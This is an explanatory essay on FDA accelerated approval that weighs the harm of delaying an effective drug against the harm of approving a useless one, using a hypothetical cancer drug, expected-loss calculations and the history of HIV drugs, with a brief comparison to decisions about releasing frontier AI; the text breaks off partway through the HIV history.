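# When promised benefits justify accepting deployment risk: lessons from accelerated drug approval

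## What accelerated approval is and the two harms it trades

Accelerated approval is a route by which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence while the company studies whether it helps patients. The FDA created the route in 1992, after years of argument over HIV drugs. Congress wrote it into law in 1997 and revised it in 2012 and again at the end of 2022. *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), an FDA draft guidance for drug companies, describes this history. The FDA has used the route extensively for cancer drugs and still does. In September 2026, *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM* (2026), in The Cancer Letter, reported its use for iberdomide, which patients take with other drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

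Accelerated approval exists because some patients die without a drug that works while a regulator waits for proof, but approving a drug before then exposes patients to one that may fail or injure them. Anyone deciding whether a promised benefit justifies releasing a product with unknown risks faces a similar choice, and medicine has decades of recorded experience with it.

### From the laboratory to regular approval

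A hypothetical pill, Tarvex, is meant for people with advanced lung cancer whose tumours no longer respond to the standard drugs. It has killed cancer cells in the laboratory, and animals have tolerated it. *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (Bodie, 2021), a report by the research service of the US Congress, describes the next steps for such a drug. The company applies to the FDA for permission to test the pill in people, explaining how it makes the drug, how it will run the study and who will run it. Testing may begin if the agency does not object within 30 days. A separate review board checks that volunteers know the drug is experimental and that researchers keep the risks to them low.

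Human testing normally has three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give Tarvex to a small number of people to find a suitable dose, learn how the body breaks the drug down and catch immediate side effects. Phase 2 gives an early indication of whether it works against the cancer. Phase 3 is a large trial with enough patients, perhaps 600 for Tarvex, to distinguish a real effect from chance. A computer randomly assigns half of them to Tarvex and half to chemotherapy, so that the groups differ, on average, only in their treatment. Researchers then record how long patients in each group live.

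The company then files a marketing application containing the trial data. The FDA grants regular approval, which it also calls traditional approval, if its reviewers accept that Tarvex is safe for its stated use and has a clinical benefit, meaning that it improves how patients feel, function or survive. Before approval, a patient who wants Tarvex must generally join a trial, apart from narrow exceptions under expanded access and the Right to Try law.

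All this takes years, and survival data often take the longest, because researchers cannot compare how long two groups live until many of the patients have died.

### What the first scans can show

Scans give results much sooner. Say 100 patients take Tarvex in Phase 2, with no comparison group, and after a few months doctors see much smaller tumours in 35 of them. Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for clinical benefit because doctors can read it earlier. It is a reason to expect a longer or easier life, but is not in itself either of those benefits.

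The FDA's 2023 draft guidance, *Clinical Trial Considerations to Support Accelerated Approval of Oncology Therapeutics*, explains why the agency has accepted tumour shrinkage as evidence from trials with no comparison group. Malignant tumours do not usually shrink on their own, so when they shrink during treatment, the drug is probably the cause. The guidance also lists the limits of such trials. They cannot show whether Tarvex patients live longer, because those patients can be compared only with patients from older trials, who may have been healthier or sicker to begin with. If three patients develop severe lung inflammation, doctors cannot be sure whether the drug or the cancer caused it. A side effect that affects one patient in 500 will probably not appear in a trial of 100. The FDA therefore prefers a randomised trial even for accelerated approval, though it allows exceptions.

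Some surrogates are much more reliable than others. Researchers have found in trials of many different drugs that lowering blood pressure reduces strokes, and the FDA accepts lower blood pressure as grounds for regular approval. But a drug that lowers a fever may do nothing to the infection causing it. Clearing tuberculosis bacteria from a patient's sputum falls between these two, and the FDA has treated it as reasonably likely to predict that the infection will resolve. Even a consistent statistical link can mislead. People with more HDL cholesterol tend to have less heart disease, but drugs that raised it did not bring the expected heart benefits.

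Some surrogate endpoints are enough for regular approval, so the type of approval is an imperfect guide to how much is known about survival. In *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported on a JAMA study of two decades of adult cancer drugs. Most of the approvals were regular, were for additional uses of a drug, and rested on surrogate endpoints.

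### The legal test

The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* governs accelerated approval. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, as advanced lung cancer is, and the FDA must take into account what other treatments exist. The agency's regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), are stricter on this point and require the drug to offer a "meaningful therapeutic benefit" over existing treatments, for instance by working in patients whom those treatments do not help or who cannot tolerate them. Tarvex meets this requirement because its patients have run out of standard drugs. A drug must also have an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", though an early clinical measure, such as short-term relief in a chronic disease, can sometimes serve in place of the surrogate.

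Approval depends mostly on what counts as "reasonably likely", and Congress put no number on it. The FDA calls the decision a matter of judgment, and in the 2024 draft its staff decline to specify what clinical evidence is enough, saying that each case differs. They do say that a measurable effect in the body must be backed by a plausible biological explanation of how it would help patients, and by data. The best data come from earlier trials in which the treatments that moved the surrogate most also helped patients most. So a reviewer of Tarvex would want to know whether other lung cancer drugs that shrank tumours also lengthened lives, and whether 35 responses in 100 patients, lasting as long as these did, is a big enough effect to matter.

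Congress kept the ordinary standard of "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials for accelerated approval, so the company must still show convincingly that Tarvex shrinks tumours. But the FDA takes on trust that smaller tumours will lead to longer life. In practice, the trials also tend to be smaller or shorter than those behind a regular approval, so reviewers know less about rare or late side effects.

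Some commenters on the 1992 rule feared it would put ineffective drugs on the market. The FDA answered that it did not expect large numbers of them, because the rule applied only to drugs that treated serious illnesses and improved on existing treatment, and because a surrogate had to meet the "reasonably likely" standard.

### From approval to final survival data

Suppose the FDA grants Tarvex accelerated approval a year after the first scans. Doctors can then prescribe it, but the company must state on the label that the benefit is uncertain and complete a confirmatory trial, which tests for clinical benefit. For Tarvex, this is the 600-patient comparison with chemotherapy.

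Approval makes that trial harder to finish, since a patient who can get Tarvex on prescription has little reason to accept an even chance of chemotherapy. Companies can avoid this problem by testing the drug in an earlier stage of the same cancer, for which it is not yet on sale, or by running a single randomised trial that uses early scans to support accelerated approval and measures survival later. Some companies have still started trials late or let them stall, so the 2022 amendments allow the FDA to require that a trial be under way before it approves the drug. *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), another FDA draft guidance, says the agency generally intends to do so, with exceptions for some rare diseases. It also puts the median time from accelerated approval to verified benefit in cancer at about three years, but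 that figure leaves out the drugs that failed and so does not show how long they stayed on sale.

Three years after approval, the survival results for Tarvex come in. Suppose patients on Tarvex lived a median of 18 months and those on chemotherapy 13. The FDA lifts the requirement for further study, and the drug now has, in effect, a regular approval, a change the agency informally calls conversion. Suppose instead that the medians were 13.2 and 13.0 months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tumours did shrink, but they may have grown back quickly, or the side effects may have shortened lives as much as the shrinkage extended them. The FDA may then start to withdraw the approval, or the company may ask it to.

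The FDA may withdraw approval if the trial fails, if the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence, if other evidence undermines the case that the drug is safe or effective, or if the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material. The law does not require withdrawal in any of these cases, and the company has a right to be heard first. Tarvex could therefore fail its trial and stay in pharmacies for some time.

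### The two harms

When the FDA makes its first decision, it knows that 35 tumours shrank but not which outcome will follow. It can choose only when to approve the drug.

| | Approve now, on the scans | Approve later, on survival data |
|---|---|---|
| **Tarvex works** | Patients gain the extra months from the start | *Harm of delay:* patients who need the drug during the wait lose the extra months |
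| **Tarvex does not work** | *Harm of early approval:* patients bear side effects, and perhaps pass up something better, for no gain | The FDA refuses the drug, and few people outside the trials have taken it |

The harm of delay is what people lose when a product that works reaches them later than it could have. The harm of early approval is what people lose when a product goes on sale before anyone knows that it fails or injures. If 10,000 Americans a year become ill enough to take Tarvex, and survival data take three more years, either harm could fall on the same 30,000 people. How much proof to require can partly be calculated, and it depends on how deadly the disease is.

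Accelerated approval is an attempt to make a drug available early and still find out whether it works. That depends on finishing the confirmatory trial, which early sale can hinder. At a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the lawyer William Schultz described the dispute this causes. Some patients say they have no time to wait and will accept the risk that a drug does nothing. Others reply that if drugs come out too early, patients will not join trials, and nobody will ever learn which drugs work. On the second view, early approval harms everyone who gets the disease later, as well as the people who took the drug.

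### Victims with names and victims without

Suppose Tarvex goes on sale early and a 58-year-old woman dies of lung inflammation three weeks after starting it. Her doctors know what she took and when, her family can sue, and a reporter can print her name. Now suppose instead that the FDA waits three years and Tarvex turns out to work. Patients die of lung cancer during the wait, and their death certificates don't mention the delay. Researchers learn the average gain from the trial, but they can't tell which of the patients who died would have benefited.

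In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market organisation, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulators have an incentive to ask for more proof than is good for patients. Officials who approve a bad drug face identifiable victims and hostile newspaper stories, but those who hold back a good one face neither, because the people it would have saved lie in what he calls an "invisible graveyard". Tabarrok adds that expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs, and that a wrongly approved drug is easier to discover than a wrongly rejected one, because testing continues after a drug goes on sale, while a rejected drug is rarely reconsidered.

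The point about blame seems right, but it concerns motive and cannot by itself establish how strict the FDA is. It also fits poorly with accelerated approval, since an agency that cared only about avoiding visible victims would hardly have written a rule likely to create some. Some victims of delay also have names. The Right to Try law is named after four people, and Bodie recounts that its supporters campaigned by publicising individual patients who could not get experimental drugs. Those patients knew of a particular drug and could ask for it. People who will fall ill two years from now cannot yet ask for a drug, and Tabarrok's argument is strongest for them.

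The claim that approval mistakes correct themselves is weaker, because it holds only if somebody finishes the trial, and the FDA concedes that some trials have stalled. A drug is also not necessarily lost when the FDA holds it back until the survival data arrive. The FDA would reconsider Tarvex in three years. A drug is lost for good when its maker abandons it, which may well happen if the maker is a small company that cannot afford to wait.

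Other critics think the FDA already puts too much weight on speed. In a comment on the agency's guidance, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen said researchers had found high therapeutic value in only 39% of 90 uses for which drugs received accelerated approval between 2007 and 2021. A drug can work without having high therapeutic value, so the other 61% were not all failures. But the less valuable the drugs are, the less harm the FDA prevents by approving them sooner.

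People who argue about the pace of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, weigh the same two harms because developers and governments must also decide about release before anyone knows which row of the table they are in. Those who want to go faster point to diseases that AI might help cure and to the people who will die of them in the meantime, who are as hard to name as the patients in Tabarrok's graveyard. Those who want to go slower point to what a dangerous model could do before its makers understood it. The drug comparison is weaker on the question of who bears the danger. Tarvex puts at risk people with lung cancer who choose to take it, whereas a powerful AI model also brings third-party risk, which falls on people who neither chose the product nor use it.

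## A calculation of how much proof to ask for when the disease is fatal

A regulator can compare the harm of delay with the harm of early approval by measuring both in months of life. Suppose that Tarvex, if it works, gives each patient six extra months on average, and that if it does not work, its side effects cost each patient two. Call the gain B and the loss H. Let p be the chance that Tarvex works, as reviewers judge it from the scans and from the record of similar drugs. For the average patient, approving the drug now is better than refusing it whenever

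p × B > (1 − p) × H

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. They are equal when p = H ÷ (B + H), which here is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. A reviewer who gives Tarvex a 40% chance of working should approve it, even though it will probably turn out to be useless. The expected gain is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months per patient, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 months.

In a milder disease, the same side effects would require much more confidence that the drug works. If a working drug were worth only half a month of good health, the threshold would be 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%.

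### Adding the option to wait

This rule suits a regulator who must approve a drug now or never. The FDA can also wait for the confirmatory trial, so its choice affects only the patients who need the drug before the trial ends. Suppose there are 10,000 patients a year, the trial lasts three years, and Tarvex has a 40% chance of working.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need the drug during the trial | 10,000 × 3 | 30,000 patients |
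| Gain that waiting forgoes | 30,000 × 0.4 × 6 | 72,000 patient-months |
| Loss that waiting avoids | 30,000 × 0.6 × 2 | 36,000 patient-months |
| **Advantage of approving early** | 72,000 − 36,000 | **+36,000 patient-months** |
| Loss if a useless drug stays in use ten more years | 10,000 × 10 × 0.6 × 2 | 120,000 patient-months |
| **Advantage of approving early if nobody finishes the trial** | 36,000 − 120,000 | **−84,000 patient-months** |

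The first comparison stops at three years because the two policies have the same result once the trial reports. The FDA keeps a drug that works and withdraws one that does not. The second comparison assumes that early sale prevents the trial from being completed, perhaps because patients who can buy Tarvex refuse to join. The extra ten years add nothing to the gain, since patients would also have had a working drug after a successful trial. They add only the harm done if the drug is useless and stays on sale because nobody has found out.

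Each extra year that a useless drug stays on sale loses 12,000 patient-months, so three extra years cancel the whole advantage of approving early. The two policies also tie if there is a 30% chance that the trial will never finish, because the expected loss is then 0.3 × 120,000 = 36,000 patient-months. If the regulator is sure that the trial will never finish, Tarvex needs a 59% chance of working to justify early approval, up from 25%. How often companies leave trials unfinished can therefore matter as much as the quality of the drug. The calculation also assumes that patients can stop taking Tarvex if the trial shows that it doesn't work, which they could not do with a treatment that permanently alters their cells.

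### How strong a trial result to demand

The table assumes that a finished trial gives the right answer, but trials can be wrong. Even if Tarvex does nothing, the 300 patients who take it may happen to outlive the 300 on chemotherapy. To limit this risk, the usual statistical standard requires a result that a useless drug would reach by luck in no more than 2.5% of trials. A trial can also miss a drug that works, and companies commonly recruit enough patients to hold that risk to 10% or 20%.

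The 2.5% is the chance that a drug that doesn't work will pass its trials. Pharmalot's *Why the FDA should take more chances on riskier drugs*, a newspaper column, instead describes it as the highest chance the FDA will accept that a drug does not work, which also depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose companies test 2,000 drugs, half of them work, and 90% of those pass. Then 900 good drugs pass along with 25 useless ones, so under 3% of the drugs that pass are useless. If only 200 of the 2,000 work, 180 good drugs pass along with 45 useless ones, so 20% of the drugs that pass are useless.

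Should the 2.5% be the same for every disease? Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate the best figure for each. Both were at MIT, where Lo is a finance professor. Their model covers a disease that N people have, and a trial that gives the new drug to n patients and a placebo or the existing treatment to n others. A useless drug does harm c₁, through its side effects, to each person who takes it. When a drug works, each person who goes without it suffers harm c₂. Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes the trial and β the chance that a working drug fails it. The expected harm is then:

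- If the drug is useless: N × c₁ × α + n × c₁
- If the drug works: N × c₂ × β + γ × n × N × c₂

The first term in each line is the harm from a wrong decision, which falls on everyone with the disease. The second is the harm from running the trial. When the drug is useless, the volunteers who take it suffer side effects. When it works, every additional volunteer lengthens the trial and delays a good drug for everybody else. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so a trial with 1,000 patients in each group does harm equal to 4% of all the harm that the drug could prevent. They treat the two cases as equally likely, average the two lines, and find the trial size and pass mark that minimize the average.

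### Setting the costs from death and disability data

The answer depends heavily on c₁ and c₂, and Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated both from a 2010 study of how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. That study weights each condition from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005, and the last phase of cancer without medication has 0.519. They scored a disease's severity by adding its deaths to the weighted years that patients lived with disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as c₁ for every disease.

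The approve-now rule applies here, with c₂ as the gain B and c₁ as the loss H. At the best pass mark, the regulator approves a drug when the trial result puts the chance that it works above c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂). This threshold is 0.07 ÷ 0.78, or 9%, for pancreatic cancer and 0.07 ÷ 0.12, or 58%, for prostate cancer. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) gives the general form of this rule. If the loss from a wrong approval is K times the loss from a wrong rejection, the regulator should refuse a drug whenever the chance that it is useless exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + K).

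A pass mark is a number of standard errors, the unit in which statisticians measure how far a result stands from zero. The usual 2.5% corresponds to a mark of 1.96. Let s be the average result that a working drug would produce in the trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo show that the best mark is

s ÷ 2 − ln(c₂ ÷ c₁) ÷ s

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the logarithm would be zero and the best mark would lie halfway between the average results of a useless drug and a working one. A deadlier disease lowers the mark. Their best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes s about 2.83. The halfway point is then about 1.42, and the deadliness of the disease lowers the mark by about 0.82, to 0.6. A useless drug would beat that mark by luck more than a quarter of the time.

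| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

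By this calculation, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and about twice as high as it should be for prostate cancer. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

Most of the gain in pancreatic cancer comes from missing fewer of the drugs that work. An ordinary trial, with a 2.5% standard and a 10% chance of missing a good drug, has an expected harm of about 1,300 in the model's units, where one death counts as 1. Missed drugs account for about 800 of that. The best trial lowers the total to about 690. It adds about 190 in side effects from useless drugs but cuts the harm from missed drugs to about 100. It is also smaller, which reduces the harm from delay.

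Montazerhodjat and Lo also used the model to find the disease for which an ordinary trial of this kind would be best. It would have a severity of 0.02 and affect about 17,500 people, making it milder and rarer than nearly all of the 25 major causes of death on their list.

### Ten cancer trials

A follow-up study applied the method to ten large trials of the Alliance for Clinical Trials in Oncology, a network funded by the US National Cancer Institute. It replaced some of the cruder assumptions and gave a new drug a 35% chance of working, an estimate from the history of cancer drugs. It assumed that a working drug would lengthen the patient's remaining life by 30%, while a useless one would shorten it by two months and make it less comfortable. A harmful drug that was approved would stay on sale for ten years.

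For glioblastoma, a fast-growing brain cancer, the Alliance had planned a trial of 400 patients and had already loosened the standard to a 5% chance of passing a useless drug. The method produced a design with 104 patients and a 47.5% chance. In stage III colon cancer, where 79% of patients live at least five years, the method's design was close to the real one, with 2,232 patients compared with 2,500 and a 2.3% chance of passing a useless drug compared with 2.5%.

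The calculation supported a looser standard of proof for advanced prostate cancer and a stricter one for early disease. In men whose cancer had spread and no longer responded to hormone treatment, the best threshold was 20.4%, eight times the trial's own. In early prostate cancer it was 0.9%. The 2015 paper had given one severity score to 3.7 million men with prostate cancer, most of whom were in no immediate danger, so its strict threshold would have been wrong for the men who were dying of the disease.

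The glioblastoma figure is hard to accept as a standard of proof. A useless drug would pass nearly half the time, so doctors would learn little from a pass. The model produces this figure because the only harm it counts from a useless drug is side effects. If there were none, the best policy under the model would be to approve most drugs after hardly any testing. The model leaves out the price of a drug and what doctors and later researchers lose when they cannot tell which approved drugs work.

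### The older case against caution

These results support one side of an argument that began in 1962, when Congress started requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the requirement had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and had cost patients more than it saved them. At about the same time William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that many new drugs had reached British patients first. People came to call this gap the drug lag. The lag is evidence of harm only to the extent that the late drugs worked and did something that older drugs did not.

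Montazerhodjat and Lo offered a way to calculate how much proof to require, and Tabarrok built his FEE essay around their paper. He thinks it understates the harm of caution, partly because it treats the supply of new drugs as fixed. He also points out that a disease that is mild on average can severely disable some people, and that a single standard for the disease fails them. He would have the FDA test and grade drugs, much as the magazine Consumer Reports rates products, and leave the choice to patients and their doctors. This depends on doctors, hospitals and insurers sorting good drugs from bad without the FDA's veto. Tabarrok concedes that this is debatable, but he is encouraged by the evidence on off-label prescribing, in which doctors prescribe drugs for conditions the FDA has not approved them to treat.

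Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) add a psychological bias to the fear of blame that Tabarrok describes. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, they argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to harm from its actions relative to harm from its inaction. If they are right, the agency's implicit H is larger than the real loss to patients, which would raise its threshold for every drug.

### Objections to the calculation

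An FDA official, speaking anonymously to Pharmalot, called Lo's work "an overly simplistic analysis" and said the agency already had ways to help dying patients, such as accelerated approval. The criticism has some basis. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the FDA adjusts the acceptable risk of failure case by case, so patients who have run out of treatments can get drugs that newly diagnosed patients might think too risky. But accelerated approval mainly changes what a company must measure. Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the FDA's published descriptions of its faster programmes about using a different statistical standard or adjusting it to the severity of the disease.

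The 2015 model is simplistic in a way that favours its conclusion. It sets the harm of missing a working drug equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug were a cure, but a drug that adds five months to the life of someone with pancreatic cancer removes only part of that burden. The ten-to-one ratio of harms behind the original 27.9% depends on this error, but the main result does not, since the follow-up corrected it and still got 26.6% for late-stage pancreatic cancer.

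A larger difficulty is that the results depend heavily on the starting value of p. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of the drugs entering these trials work, and reported that a 60% chance would raise the best figure for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. The same formulas give about 14% if the chance is 35%, and about 4% if it is 10%, close to the standard they criticise. The follow-up was just as sensitive, with its figure for brain cancer falling from 48% to 19% when the chance was lowered from 35% to 20%. So someone who thinks most new drugs for a disease will fail can accept the whole method and still defend something near the usual standard.

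Changing the standard may also change the chance that a drug works. If companies know that a useless drug has a good chance of passing, more of them will bring weak candidates to trial. Under the 2015 pass mark for pancreatic cancer, about 22% of the drugs that pass are useless if half of the 2,000 work, and 72% are useless if only 200 work. Tabarrok counts the investment that looser approval encourages as a benefit, but looser approval also encourages investment in poor drugs. Lo's model leaves out both effects.

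The follow-up acknowledged that high error rates could encourage marginal drugs. It suggested a new kind of approval that would expire on a fixed date unless further data confirmed that the drug works. In the Tarvex example, an expiry date would prevent the ten years of useless sales. It would also take a good drug off the market if its maker had not finished the trial, though the maker of a good drug would have a strong incentive to finish.

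### The FDA's 2026 guidance

In January 2026 the FDA published a draft that allows this kind of reasoning, at least on paper, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Bayesian methods start from a prior, a statement of how likely different results are before the trial, and update it with the trial's data. This gives a direct probability that the drug works, which is the p in the approve-now rule and which the usual 2.5% standard does not provide.

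The draft describes several ways to decide what counts as success. A company can set its Bayesian pass mark so that a useless drug would still pass only 2.5% of the time, which keeps the old standard. If the prior accurately sums up the earlier evidence, the company and the FDA can instead judge whether the remaining chance that the drug does not work is acceptable for the disease in question. If the final probability that it works is 98%, for example, they would decide whether a 2% chance that it does not is small enough. The draft also allows for choosing the standard that minimizes the expected loss, weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. It mentions the seriousness of the disease and the availability of other treatments as considerations. Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed essentially the same expected-loss approach.

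In the JAMA commentary *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek write that the FDA is making a major break with the past by no longer insisting on the false-positive limit when a company has substantial prior information. They worry that companies will slip in optimistic assumptions by choosing a favourable prior. They argue that companies should state the prior clearly and show reviewers how much it affects the result.

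As safeguards, the draft tells companies to settle the prior before the trial and test how the design would perform if the prior were wrong. It also suggests a sceptical prior, one that makes large benefits unlikely from the start, where several related drugs have already failed. James Travis, an FDA statistician, says on the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that companies should not leave out unfavourable evidence, and that earlier data used to support an approval should ideally be as good as data from a Phase 3 trial. For Tarvex, that would limit how much the company could rely on its 100 scans. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) concludes that companies get more flexibility in return for more work in advance, including simulations and computer code that the FDA can check.

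In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria that prevents a recurring bowel infection, after a Phase 3 trial that formally included results from an earlier trial. A company that uses prior data in this way must still check how often its trial design would give a misleading result. Sokolova and colleagues, who favour Bayesian trials, say that those meant to confirm a benefit still need success criteria fixed in advance and simulations of how the design performs.

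The draft also doesn't say how much weight to give failing to approve an effective drug compared with approving a useless one. Gelman and colleagues note that its advice on success criteria is less concrete than its advice on priors, which leaves room to decide case by case. A company with a drug for pancreatic cancer may now propose a looser standard than a company with a drug for diabetes, but it has to persuade the FDA to accept the numbers.

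## HIV drugs and heart-rhythm drugs in the 1980s and 1990s

When the only evidence for a drug is its effect on a surrogate endpoint, the chance that it works depends on how well the surrogate predicts what happens to patients. In the late 1980s American doctors were relying on two surrogates that nobody had properly tested: a blood count in people with HIV, and the number of irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. When the FDA wrote the accelerated approval rule, it used the HIV drugs as a precedent and the heart drugs as a warning.

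### The campaign for earlier access

HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that direct the immune system, until the patient can no longer fight off infections. Zidovudine (AZT) was the first drug approved against it. Nichols (1991), in *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*, describes how fast it reached patients. In February 1986 researchers at 12 medical centres began a trial in people with AIDS or a severe related illness, giving 145 the drug and 137 a placebo. By September, 19 people on the placebo had died, compared with one on zidovudine. The researchers stopped the trial, and the FDA approved the drug in March 1987 without a Phase 3 trial.

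Zidovudine was still the only licensed HIV drug three years later, though many patients could not tolerate it or did not respond to it. On 11 October 1988 ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, held a protest of about 1,500 activists at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. Some demonstrators lay on the ground holding cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". ACT UP's written demands were more moderate than its slogans. It was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", only to work faster, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). ACT UP had also given protesters a handbook of more than forty pages on how drug approval worked.

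Ten days after the protest, the FDA published a rule that let companies skip Phase 3 if a well-planned Phase 2 trial showed that a drug for a life-threatening disease improved survival or prevented irreversible harm. Nichols estimated the time saved at two to three years. The protest was at most one cause of the rule, since the agency can hardly have written it in ten days and zidovudine had already taken the same path. Activists and the FDA still disagree about who deserves credit. The activist Peter Staley complained to POZ that David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner in 1990, left activists out of his later account of accelerated approval.

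Staley's main example was the parallel track, a policy that let companies give an unapproved drug to people with HIV who had no other treatment and could not join a trial, while the trials continued. Didanosine (ddI) was the prototype, and about 16,000 people took it this way, according to *Access Versus Answers* (Harrington, 1996), a memoir by a leading AIDS activist. In March 1990 newspapers reported that these patients were dying at a much higher rate than patients in the ddI trials. The FDA, the manufacturer and patient advocates replied that the parallel-track patients had been sicker to begin with. This was probably true, but the programme had no comparison group, so its data could not confirm it. Harrington later thought that a much larger trial would have given an answer in six months instead of three years, and made the parallel track unnecessary.

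### Didanosine and the 1992 rule

The FDA approved ddI in October 1991 for patients whom zidovudine had failed or harmed. In the main comparison, patients who stayed on zidovudine kept losing CD4 cells, while those who switched to ddI had gained about 15 per microlitre of blood after eight weeks, a small gain given that a healthy adult has at least 500. It was new for the FDA to accept a surrogate marker, here the CD4 count, whose link to survival was still in doubt. BioWorld reported that the agency had never before based an approval on surrogate markers, but it had long approved blood pressure drugs for lowering blood pressure.

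The FDA had some protection if approving ddI turned out to be a mistake. A government-funded trial measuring illness and death was nearly complete, and the manufacturer had agreed to withdraw the drug quickly if it failed. Within months, the trial results showed that switching to ddI was modestly better than staying on zidovudine. "We took a risk when we approved ddI," Kessler told BioWorld in April 1992, adding that on balance the FDA had been proved right.

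The FDA proposed the accelerated approval rule the same month and completed it in December. Its critics included Paul Leber, who ran the agency's neuropharmacology division. He wrote that the rule relied on "the speculations of experts" about untested surrogates, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act*. In the final rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), the FDA presented the new safeguards as a way to ensure that later drugs, like ddI, would have a trial under way and could be withdrawn quickly.

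Another HIV drug of the time, zalcitabine (ddC), soon showed why the safeguards mattered. The FDA approved it for use with zidovudine based on CD4 counts from a trial with many small groups. Harrington says the manufacturer, Roche, promised follow-up studies but never carried them out. In 1993, a separate trial found no overall advantage from adding ddC in patients who had already taken zidovudine.

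### Concorde

Zidovudine had kept very sick people alive, so many doctors expected it to do more good if patients started it before they had symptoms. Two American trials seemed to confirm this, since the drug delayed the onset of AIDS over about a year. *Concorde* (1994) reports a longer trial by British, Irish and French researchers. They randomly assigned 1,749 people with HIV and no symptoms to start zidovudine at once or to take a placebo first. The placebo group started the drug when they became ill or, after a change to the plan in 1989, when their CD4 counts stayed low. The researchers followed the participants for a median of 3.3 years.

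| | Zidovudine at once | Zidovudine later |
|---|---|---|
| People | 877 | 872 |
| Share of time before illness spent on the drug | 81% | 16% |
| Median change in CD4 count after three months | +20 | −9 |
| Developed AIDS or died within three years | 18% | 18% |
| Alive after three years | 92% | 94% |
| Deaths during the whole trial | 96 | 76 |
| Stopped the capsules because of side effects | 99 | 38 |

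The CD4 gap of about 30 cells lasted for at least three years, but the group with the higher counts lived no longer. The 20 extra deaths among people who started treatment at once could easily have been due to chance, and doctors judged that 15 of the 96 deaths in that group, against 7 of the 76 in the other, were unlikely to be related to HIV or the drug. The trial therefore does not show that early zidovudine killed people, but it makes a large survival benefit very unlikely. It also helps to explain the American results, because people who started at once did fall ill a little more slowly in the first year, before the advantage disappeared. If a trial had used falls in CD4 count as its outcome, it could have been stopped early and early treatment declared a success.

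The researchers suggested two explanations. Zidovudine may have pushed poorly functioning CD4 cells into the bloodstream, which would raise the count without strengthening the immune system, or the rise may have been too small and brief to matter. Under either explanation, people with low CD4 counts still become ill sooner, but a measure that predicts who will become ill may not show what a particular drug will do for them.

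Concorde tested one weak drug, but some people drew too broad a lesson from it. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* describes how Concorde's results left many scientists, doctors and activists reluctant to recommend early treatment into the 2000s, by which time the drugs were far better. The START trial, which enrolled 4,685 people with high CD4 counts, settled the question in 2015, when its monitoring board concluded that starting modern treatment immediately was better than waiting.

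### Protease inhibitors and a better surrogate

After Concorde, some activists changed their demands. Harrington and his allies in the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which had grown out of ACT UP, had helped win early access. They now feared that patients were getting drugs nobody knew how to use. Harrington wrote that most people with HIV did not want to take toxic and expensive drugs without clear evidence of benefit.

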